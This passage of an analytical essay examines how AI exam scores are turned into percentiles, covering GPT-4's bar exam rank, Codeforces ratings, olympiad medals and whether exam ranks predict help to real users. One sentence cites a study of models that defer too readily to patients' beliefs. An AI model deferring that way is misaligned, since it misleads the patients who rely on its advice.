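| Pass mark 273, as in Arizona | 62 | 42 |

Given the published mean score for first-time takers, GPT-4 would be at the 90th percentile of that group only if the standard deviation of their scores were about 8, which is impossible if a quarter of them fail.

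The least reliable figure is the one placing GPT-4's written work at the 15th percentile among those who passed. To get it, Martínez removed every written score below 135, which assumes that nobody can pass with a weak written half. A strong MBE score can make up for one, and he concedes in a footnote that the assumption is implausible. He expected any underestimate on one half to balance an overestimate on the other. But if the halves correlate at 0.7, GPT-4's written score of 140 is at about the 20th percentile of first-timers who passed, while its MBE rank hardly changes. Its written work would still rank well below that of most successful candidates.

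Martínez calls the people who passed "qualified attorneys", which is a little too broad because his curve covers only people who passed at the first attempt. Many lawyers passed later, probably with lower scores on average, so GPT-4's rank among everyone who qualifies is likely to be somewhat higher than the 45th percentile. The label might also suggest practising lawyers, but neither study tested them, and they would have forgotten some of the material since their exam.

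Candidates also have little reason to score far above the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez, speaking to New York lawyers, compared this to a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster. A rank among bar candidates therefore reflects how hard they chose to study as well as how well they could do, and it may overstate a model's ability.

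Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time test takers, or with those who passed if the claim is about lawyers. OpenAI's phrase was "test takers", which includes people repeating the exam. Compared with everyone who takes the exam in a year, GPT-4 would fall between the 68th and 89th percentiles, and closer to the 68th because more people take it in July than in February. The February candidates alone are the hardest group to justify, because readers wouldn't guess that they were the comparison group unless told.

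### Did GPT-4 really score 298?

Martínez also checked the score itself. He ran the official multiple-choice questions through GPT-4 with Katz and colleagues' two prompts at five temperatures, five times for each combination. Over these 50 runs, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, close to the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature nor the prompt made a significant difference.

A larger change to the prompt did affect GPT-4's score on the MBE. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" above each question, accuracy fell to 70.9%, or about 150 scaled points. When he told the model that it was taking the bar exam, specified the format of the answer and included sample questions with explanations, accuracy rose to 79.5%, or about 164 points. Among first-time test takers, these scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles of the MBE.

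If the written score stays at 140, the two prompts give totals of 290 and 304. On Martínez's curve, those totals fall at the 53rd and 68th percentiles of first-timers, and at about the 31st and 54th percentiles of those who passed. The result partly supports Katz and colleagues' argument that better prompting would raise GPT-4's score. Human candidates who have taken a preparation course also know the format in advance, so the fuller prompt is arguably the fairer comparison. Even so, the wording of the prompt alone changes GPT-4's percentile among first-timers by about 15 points, which readers can't see when an announcement gives a single percentile.

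The written score is less certain. Martínez identified several ways in which Katz and colleagues departed from official grading:

- Official graders work from detailed guidelines for each essay and a list of the points that an answer should cover. Katz and colleagues reported using neither. They compared GPT-4's work with good answers from Maryland, whose examiners describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect and don't say what marks they received.
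- Official graders train for the job. The two authors who marked the answers had legal expertise but reported no training in bar exam grading.
- Official graders begin by marking 30 sample essays blind, until different graders give consistent marks. The two authors knew that they were marking a model's work.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They said they had marked conservatively and had sent samples, which the draft described as blinded, to other lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher ones. The outside marks are some reassurance, but these lawyers had no official guidelines either and saw only selected answers.

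Martínez suspects that the true score was lower, partly because GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing and two AP English exams, which also involve a lot of writing. That is weak evidence, because those exams don't reward knowledge of legal rules, and ChatGPT's bar essays were plainly worse than GPT-4's. In one answer on expert testimony, ChatGPT left out one of the rule's four requirements and began discussing a different rule, while GPT-4 covered all four. The faults in grading make the written score uncertain, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

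The conclusion that GPT-4 passed is much safer than any statement about its rank, because small grading errors change the rank a good deal. By simple proportion, nine points on the written half correspond to about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and many pairs of graders would disagree by more than that. If GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer, its total would be 289, at the 52nd percentile of first-timers and the 30th of those who passed. If it deserved nine more, it would be at the 71st and the 58th. To fail at a pass mark of 270, it would have had to lose 28 points, for an average mark of about 3.4 instead of 4.2.

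### What the authors and OpenAI replied

Katz and Bommarito rejected the re-analysis when the preprint appeared. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they stood by the 90th percentile and said it was conservative because they had thrown out high essay scores for GPT-4 and used exam results from before the pandemic, when, according to anecdotal evidence, law students learned more.

Discarding high marks may well have made the score of 298 conservative, but it has no bearing on the choice to compare GPT-4 with February candidates. The pandemic doesn't justify that choice either, because the July chart also predates it. If later candidates were weaker, GPT-4's rank would rise against both groups. Martínez's mean for first-timers comes from an NCBE article published in 2022. With his standard deviation, 298 would reach the 90th percentile of first-timers only if their mean were about 253,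 which is 34 points below his estimate and a failing score in every state that uses the exam.

Both sides agreed that any UBE percentile is uncertain because score distributions are not published. Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version. That version cites Martínez's preprint, and its main text gives GPT-4's total score, the pass marks and a comparison with average human accuracy on the MBE, but no overall percentile. Katz and Bommarito kept the conclusions that their data support best, that GPT-4 passed comfortably and beat the average candidate on multiple choice.

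OpenAI has said very little about the percentile. It gave Reuters no immediate comment in 2023 and didn't reply to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* in 2024. When the journal article came out, a spokesperson responded to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* by pointing to a line in the technical report that credits Casetext and Stanford's CodeX with running the exam but doesn't explain where the percentile came from.

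### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against the same people

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 got almost as much attention as the 90th percentile. OpenAI's figures for the two models, the 10th and 90th percentiles, came from one footnote, but that footnote put GPT-3.5 below the 10th. On the February chart, GPT-3.5's score of 213 is at about the 2nd percentile.

| Reference group | GPT-3.5 (score 213) | GPT-4 (score 298) | Gain in percentile points |
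|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Illinois candidates, February | 2 | 90 | 88 |
| Illinois candidates, July | 1 | 68 | 67 |
| First-timers | 2 | 62 | 60 |
| First-timers who passed | 0 | 45 | 45 |

GPT-4's score is 85 points higher than GPT-3.5's in every row, a gain of about 2.4 standard deviations among first-timers. That is a very large improvement for one generation of models. Martínez calls it impressive, arguably more so because GPT-3.5 was weaker than OpenAI suggested. But the gain in percentile points ranges from 45 to 88 depending on the comparison group. Measured against first-timers, it is smaller than the 68-point gain on the biology olympiad, so it is no longer the largest in OpenAI's table of exams.

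### Bar questions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to test newer models on bar questions. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes training small open models on MBE questions, and it cites Martínez's percentiles as a correction to the near-90th claim. The researchers first ran each model without that training to check whether it had already seen the test. In *Thomson* (2026), Chen, Parker and colleagues tested a model built by Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, on a wider set of legal tasks. They reported percentages by category and gave no rank among bar candidates. On legal reasoning, the ten large models they compared scored between 66.5% and 77.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 75.2% and GPT-5.4 at 68.4%. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 75.7%, which was for the MBE alone.

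A stronger model showed the same contrast between multiple-choice and written work in India. According to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice law exams in the study, by an average of 14.3 points on a postgraduate admission test and 19.8 on an exam for judges. But when five graders marked three written papers, on court practice, professional ethics and leading cases, each gave the model a lower total than the human. The gap ranged from 9 to 50 marks depending on the grader, and the human totals ranged from 214.5 to 244. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, concludes that human examiners remain indispensable where marks depend on the quality of an argument.

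Models have improved since then. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tested 33 models on Thai legal questions and gave each a "Bar-standard" score. In the setting closest to a working legal assistant, where models search the current law themselves, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 7.68, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.55 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28. Muse Glimmer 30B, in seventeenth place, scored 4.93. Letting models look up the law makes the test more like legal practice and less like a bar exam, which people take without their books.

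American examiners are replacing the exam that GPT-4 took. In May 2026 the NCBE announced a report on the design and delivery of the replacement, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, and described the new exam as ready to launch. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, cites the report. Ranking a model on the new exam will require a score distribution from the people who take it, because the old Illinois charts won't apply.

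## What do contest ratings and medals show?

GPT-4's bar exam percentile was hard to check because nobody publishes the distribution of Uniform Bar Exam scores. Programming and mathematics contests don't have this problem, since their organisers post the standings. But most models with a contest rating never entered a contest. Their developers estimated how the models would have done, and the estimate depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the developer chooses among them.

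### How a rating works

Codeforces runs regular online contests in which people have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. The site runs each program on hidden tests. A quick solution earns more points than a slow one, and failed attempts lower the score. After the contest, the site updates the entrants' ratings.

The ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. If two contestants have ratings *A* and *B*, the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). That chance is 50% if their ratings are equal, 91% if the first is rated 400 points higher, and 99% if the first is rated 800 points higher.

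Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to get a rating from a finishing position. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a system for improving models at programming contests, describes the procedure. The researchers place the model in the standings of a past contest according to the problems it solved and its penalties. They then find the rating at which the expected number of people ahead of the model matches its place. In a contest with 1,000 entrants all rated 1,600, for example, a model that came 100th would get a rating of about 1,980, one that came 10th would get 2,400, and a winner would get 2,800. The researchers repeat this over several contests and combine the results. They add that the combined figure is not an official Codeforces rating, which depends on the site's own updates and eligibility rules.

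### Rating a model that never competed

OpenAI described its version of the method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To rate an early version of o3, the successor to o1, the company's researchers used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all held after the model's training data ended. They ran the model's programs on each problem's full set of tests and allowed ten submissions per problem.

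The researchers also had to decide what speed to assume for o3. A model can work on every problem at once, so its real times would beat most people's. For each problem that o3 solved, they gave it the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. They calculated that using o3's actual speed on a very large cluster would have produced a higher rating, so their estimate is cautious on this point.

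Human contestants can also resubmit, with a points penalty, but o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose the ten to submit. On one problem from December 2023, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3's first submission was correct. The rating therefore reflects the scoring function and a large amount of computing as well as the model.

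OpenAI raised the rating of o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, by selecting among the programs it wrote, without changing the model. Without selection, the rating was 1807 (93rd percentile). It rose to 2092 (96th) when the researchers discarded programs that failed the examples printed with each problem, and to 2214 (98th) with their full selection strategy.

### From 392 to 3471

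DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to do about as well as an ordinary contestant. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it placed in the top 54.3% on average over ten simulated contests. DeepMind submitted its programs to the Codeforces site for marking and simulated the time penalty, with bounds for the fastest and slowest possible submissions. AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted at most ten.

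GPT-4's rating of 392 in March 2023 was far lower than AlphaCode's 1238, although GPT-4 was the newer and more general model. OpenAI's models first passed AlphaCode's rating in 2024, with o1.

The highest ratings now come from 2026. In a February post on the Codeforces blog, the user dhuamanilu (2026) cited Google's figure of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google tested without tools such as code execution. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3206 for V4-Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and 3471 for a later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

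| System | Rating | Rank given | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode (2022) | 1238 | top 28% of recently active users | 10 contests; up to a million programs per problem, 10 submitted |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 392 | below the 5th percentile | 10 contests |
| o1 (2024) | 1673 | 89th percentile | contests from December 2023 and 2024 |
| o3, early version (2025) | 2724 | 99.8th percentile | 12 contests; 1,162 programs per problem, up to 10 submitted |
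| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 3206 | 23rd place | 14 contests; 32 programs per problem, 10 drawn at random |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | 3455 | none | no tools |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 3471 | none | reported by its developer |

The trend is too large to be an artefact of method. DeepSeek's method was stricter than OpenAI's in that it drew ten of the 32 programs at random, with no scoring function to find the best ones. It was looser in that the programs had to pass tests written by DeepSeek's own experts, not the official tests.

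Smaller differences between ratings mean much less. In DeepSeek's September report, V4-Pro has a rating of 3348, up 142 points from June, and the smaller V4-Flash has 3289, up from 3052. DeepSeek may have updated the models or changed the contests. Ratings also depend on the amount of reasoning. V4-Pro had a rating of 2919 at its "High" setting and 3206 at "Max".

Ratings also vary from one contest to the next. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports results for a small Nvidia model over 51 contests. The model performed like a contestant rated above 2600 in one round, but in another it solved nothing, even with eight attempts per problem, and was rated below 1000. If a model's results had a standard deviation of only 300 points between contests, its average over 14 contests would have a standard error of about 80 points. DeepSeek's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 (3168) is smaller than that, though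 testing both models on the same contests cancels some of the noise.

### An outside test in 2025

The developers of these models, or their competitors, produced all of the ratings in the table. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) is an independent test of 584 problems from Codeforces and from the leading school and university contests. Medallists from international olympiads labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it needs.

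OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first with a rating of 2116, which placed it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. The same model had reportedly been rated above 2700 when it could use a terminal and a search engine. Zheng and colleagues tested it without these tools, which probably explains part of the gap.

By Codeforces convention, a problem's difficulty is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it. On the first attempt, o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of problems rated up to 2000, 53.5% of those between 2000 and 3000, and none above 3000. No other model in the test solved any above 3000 either. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence of a gap between models and the best people, which it was in mid-2025. But they also say that more than 99.9% of contestants can't solve such problems, so solving none of them doesn't distinguish a model from a strong amateur.

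Their breakdown by type of problem is more informative. People's ratings were fairly consistent across types, while the models' varied a lot. Most models did well on problems that depend on knowing standard techniques, and most were rated below 1500 on those that require a single new insight, such as game theory puzzles. o4-mini-high was rated above grandmaster level, one of the site's top titles, in only three categories, and around 1500 on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with a judge.

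The researchers then compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model was better at turning an idea into working code, but its failures came mostly from wrong ideas. Models also often submitted programs that failed the examples printed in the problem, which a person would normally test against first. A person and a model with the same rating can therefore have quite different abilities, even within programming contests.

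OpenAI's results for o3 are just as uneven. The model solved a problem rated 3400 from August 2024 but failed one rated 2000 from March 2024.

### Who competes on Codeforces?

A Codeforces percentile compares a model with people who enter programming contests for fun or practice. DeepMind called them "a small and selected subset of all programmers". Many are students training for olympiads, and few working programmers ever enter. A model at the 89th percentile has therefore outperformed 89% of a group of enthusiasts at a skill they practise.

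The same contest result can correctly be reported as different percentiles, depending on who counts as a contestant. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% of people who entered the ten contests it was tested on, but in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months, probably because frequent entrants are stronger than occasional ones.

The same rating can also have different percentiles in different papers. DeepMind placed 1238 at about the 72nd percentile in 2022, and OpenAI placed 1258 at the 62nd in 2025. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues put 804 at about the 29th. The gap is much smaller near the top, where 2092 is at the 96th percentile in one paper and 2116 at about the 98th in the other. Counting more beginners and occasional users gives the same model a higher percentile.

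Near the top of the ratings, even large rating gains barely change the percentile. OpenAI estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active users. Since that corresponds to the 99.8th percentile, there would be about 100,000 active users, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 23rd place would be at about the 99.98th percentile. V4-Pro's rating is 482 points higher than o3's, which adds less than a fifth of a percentile point, but by the Elo formula V4-Pro would finish ahead of o3 about 94% of the time.

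### Old problems and new ones

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the machine-learning engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, the chance of a split that extreme would have been less than one in a million. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tested it on problems from different dates in 2021, the year its training data ended. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

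Contamination is a much better explanation than harder recent problems, because a steady rise in difficulty wouldn't produce a sharp break within a week of the training cutoff. Codeforces problems stay online with their solutions, so a model trained on web pages was probably trained on many of them. GPT-4's official rating of 392 looks sound because OpenAI based it on recent contests. A rating from older problems would have been far too high.

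Contamination can make a weak contestant look like a strong one. Suppose that a model can solve 30% of the problems on a test when they are new to it, and that people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The model belongs at the 25th percentile. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems and solves 30% of the rest, it scores 44%, which puts it at the 61st percentile. If it has memorised two-fifths, it scores 58% and reaches the 88th.

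To guard against this, OpenAI used contests from after its training cutoff and searched its data for similar problems. Zheng and colleagues collect each new problem during the contest, before solutions appear online. DeepSeek says the contests it used ran from May to November 2025 but gives no training cutoff alongside those dates, so readers can't tell whether the problems were in V4-Pro's training data.

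New contest problems become a less reliable test once models can train on their solutions. The problems that Zheng and colleagues collected up to April 2025 were new to the models they tested, but a model trained in 2026 may well have read the solutions. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) has a similar weakness. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won one silver and five bronze medals by the cutoffs of past olympiads, but the solutions to those contests had been public for years.

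### Programming contests under live conditions

The surest protection against memorised solutions is to enter a contest while it is happening, before any solutions exist. OpenAI did this with o1-ioi at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. Like the contestants, the system had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile.

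The same system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces. Each country selects only a few contestants for the IOI, so the median contestant there is much stronger than the median Codeforces user. The score also depended on the submission limit. When OpenAI's researchers later raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, which no student would be allowed, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal cutoff.

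By September 2025, models were beating most human contestants. At the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems within the five-hour limit. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that it would have ranked second among the teams. Willison (2025) reported on his blog that the best human team solved 11 problems and OpenAI's entry solved all 12. It solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained for the event, and one of the models chose which answers to submit.

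In 2026 an AI system also beat every student at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models that specialise in such contests. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and the cutoff for gold was 361.12.

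The score depended heavily on the method used to produce it. On the previous year's problems, the smallest of these models scored 130 before special training and 291 after it. With a procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and corrects programs, it scored 468, above the gold cutoff of 438.3. "Gold medal" therefore described the model and the procedure together. An ordinary user who took the same model's first answer to a problem would have seen performance well below a medallist's.

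### Final answers and proofs

Some mathematics contests require only a final answer and others require proofs, and models came to do well on the two kinds at different times. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A computer can mark the answers, and a contestant who finds the right number by a shaky argument gets full credit. The AIME is a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs and markers deduct points for gaps.

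In September 2024, OpenAI said that o1 ranked among the top 500 US students on the AIME. The claim was based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which the company got by generating 1,000 answers to each question and choosing among them with a learned scoring function. With a single answer per question, o1 averaged 11.1. OpenAI published both scores but gave a rank only for the higher one. A student hands in one set of answers, so 11.1 is the fairer comparison.

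*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested whether reasoning models' very good results on the AIME carried over to proofs. The researchers gave 11 leading models the 2025 USAMO problems just after the contest, so the models could not have seen the solutions, and human experts marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%.

A student who does well enough on the AIME to qualify for the USAMO has usually learned to write proofs on the way. In early 2025, models could do well on the AIME but wrote poor proofs, because developers could train them far more easily on problems with a checkable final answer than on proofs. Readers of the phrase "top 500 students" could assume that a model had both skills. The gap closed within months, so the low proof scores of spring 2025 don't show how well later models write proofs.

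### Medals at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is open to school students under 20, and each country can send up to six. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. After marking, the organisers set the medal cutoffs so that about half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, which means about one contestant in twelve wins gold. A medal therefore reflects a contestant's rank in that year's field, not a fixed standard.

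| Year and system | Score out of 42 | Time | Graders | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28, silver level | up to three days on some problems | two mathematicians, both former IMO gold medallists | 58 of 609 won gold (cutoff 29) |
| 2025, Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35, gold level | two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO coordinators | 67 of 630 won gold (cutoff 35) |
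| 2025, OpenAI's experimental model | 35, gold level | two sessions of 4.5 hours | three former IMO medallists | same contest |
| 2026, dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42, full marks | a fixed deadline | IMO organisers | 7 of 666 had full marks |

The 2024 system worked under easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it spent far longer on some of them than contestants are allowed, up to three days on a problem. A student who took that long would not have won silver. In 2025 the models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the time limit, so their results are directly comparable with the students'. OpenAI chose its own graders, while the contest's coordinators marked Google's proofs. This difference probably mattered little, because both models solved five of the six problems and had the same score.

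In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu runs the social network known in English as RedNote. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited it with the first perfect score by an AI model. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had a set period to submit their solutions. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned any human help.

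Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the 2026 problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got a perfect score of 42. InternetUA names no graders for these results, so they are weaker evidence than Xiaohongshu's. They still suggest that a perfect score was no longer exceptional for a leading model.

### When no contestant is ahead

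Six systems scored 42 points on the IMO, so their scores don't distinguish them. All six tie with the seven students who got full marks, so they have the same rank and percentile. One system may have needed a thousand times as much computing as another, or may fail on slightly harder problems, but its score and medal would be the same.

A system that beats every contestant can still improve its score, but not its percentile. At IOI 2026, Ginsburg's system scored above every student and was still 64.6 points short of a perfect score. Next year's system might score 590 and have the same rank. Reporting points would show that progress, at least until a system gets a perfect score, but reporting only "better than all contestants" would hide it.

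Codeforces ratings have no fixed maximum, but the people in a contest limit what an estimate can show. In the example with 1,000 entrants rated 1,600, a model gets 2,800 whether it wins narrowly or by a huge margin. Ratings near those of the best people are also less certain, because few contestants are strong enough to provide a useful comparison. The difference between 3455 and 3471 is almost no evidence of which model is better, especially since two companies estimated the ratings in different ways.

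When chess programs had become much stronger than any grandmaster, testers began to rate them by playing them against one another. Those ratings order the programs well but no longer show how a person would fare. Model developers could likewise use programming contests to rate their models against one another. They could also keep the human contests and report what a rank leaves out, such as the number of attempts or the cost. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2025. In their test, o4-mini-high had a higher rating than Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost less, at about $0.10 per problem compared with about $0.30.

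Outside contests, AI systems in 2026 have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. This work has no percentile because there are no human scores to compare it with. Mathematicians can only check whether the proof is correct and judge how important the question was.

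## Does a high exam rank predict useful work?

A high exam rank predicts that a model will do well on questions that include all the relevant facts. It is a much poorer predictor of how well the model will do a lawyer's or a doctor's work, or how much it will help a person who consults it. In one large trial, models recognised a relevant medical condition in about 95% of written cases, while people using the same models did so in about a third. Exam scores and usefulness have still risen together from one generation of models to the next, so a high score is some evidence that a model will be useful at work, though weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

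### What a licence shows about its holder

The bar examiners' organisation, NCBE, describes its new exam as testing "the knowledge, skills, and abilities required for competent entry-level legal practice". This is only a claim that a beginner is fit to start, and it relies on a good deal that the exam leaves out. Nearly all candidates have spent three years at law school, and people who manage to learn that much law can usually also interview a client, notice when a story doesn't add up, and ask a colleague when they are unsure. Examiners can therefore trust a pass without testing all of these abilities.

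*What is the right way of assessing AI?*, by the assessment company No More Marking, cites Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz's principle that a score matters only for the inferences it supports. An inference from a model's score can be wrong even when the test questions were not in its training data.

Recall on an exam is stronger evidence of skill in a person than in a model. Bar candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours without notes. Someone who can state the exceptions to the hearsay rule under those conditions has probably spent months applying them to practice problems. A model picks up the exceptions from the many texts that state them, so its recall is much weaker evidence that it would spot a hearsay problem in a client's rambling account. Recall also matters less at work than in the exam, because lawyers can look things up. They need the current law of a particular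 place, whereas the Uniform Bar Exam, as Alexander notes, isn't based on the law of any one jurisdiction.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems, made a similar case against OpenAI's use of exams in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They first questioned OpenAI's check for contamination. OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched the training data for exact matches. They objected that this would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. The check would miss such a question only if all three stretches contained a change, but that could happen with a bar question, where the parties' names may recur in every line. They conceded in a footnote that the bar exam was probably an exception because OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have used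 a new exam, but its multiple-choice questions were in fact old official ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument applies even if the model never saw the test questions in training. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work. A model trained on thousands of old questions can therefore answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a person needs, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do tasks with fewer precedents. Professional exams also test knowledge, the models' strong point, more than practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs instead.

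The remark about shallow reasoning is much less convincing now that models have won olympiad gold medals, in 2025 and 2026, on previously unpublished problems. The complaint about what exams leave out has held up better.

Andreas Oranje (2023), NCBE's head of assessment programmes, replied to OpenAI's announcement in the organisation's magazine, *The Bar Examiner*. He wrote that he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score. He argued that AI combines many recorded judgements in a statistically consistent way, and that anyone with access to all the world's judicial expertise should be able to work out the answers. He suggested that general models fall short because their training data also includes a lot of inaccurate material from non-experts. He thought people would remain better at judging new situations and weighing unusual circumstances.

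If stored expertise is enough for a perfect score, then a machine's score mostly measures stored expertise. Later results on the multiple-choice half fit Oranje's expectation. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reported that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar questions, for scores of 88.5% to 93.5%. GPT-4 had scored 75.7% on a different set. Descrybe was launching its own legal AI, so it had a commercial reason to make these rivals look weak rather than strong.

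### When patients ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models' medical knowledge with how much they help people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each one, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

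Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

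| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant using a model, in the final answer | under 34.5% |
| Participant in the control group, in the final answer | about 47% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

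About 26 percentage points of the gap arose because the models did worse in conversation than with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more later in only seven of those. At least another 34 points of the gap arose between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the right advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

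Bean and colleagues then gave the models 236 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, about the same medical conditions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario succeeded. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' success rates were largely uncorrelated. The trial included only three models, so it can't show whether a model with a better exam score would generally be more helpful.

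Simulated patients didn't predict the results either. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it succeeded in different scenarios.

The models Bean and colleagues tested are old, so their results may not apply to current ones. By October 2026, the free versions of the two most popular chat assistants ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of models that defer too readily to patients' beliefs. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

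As the objection suggests, the gap may well be smaller today. But the 2024 models already recognised a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have closed very little of it. A better assistant would have to ask the right follow-up questions and make its conclusion hard to miss, and a multiple-choice exam measures neither. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a July commentary on letting models sort patients by urgency without a doctor, reaches the same conclusion, that "the deficit is not knowledge". But its evidence on real users is the same Oxford trial, so it doesn't show that the newest models still have the problem.

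Doctors can judge a model's advice better than patients can. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions. The model had answered 86.4% of the eligible questions correctly, and the invitation didn't mention that some of its answers would be wrong. Its help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. The model's score indicates how often it will be wrong, but the harm depends on whether the doctor notices the error.

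### What happened when law students used the tools

Even by its corrected rank, GPT-4 beat most first-time bar candidates. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) tested how much it helped with legal work. They randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

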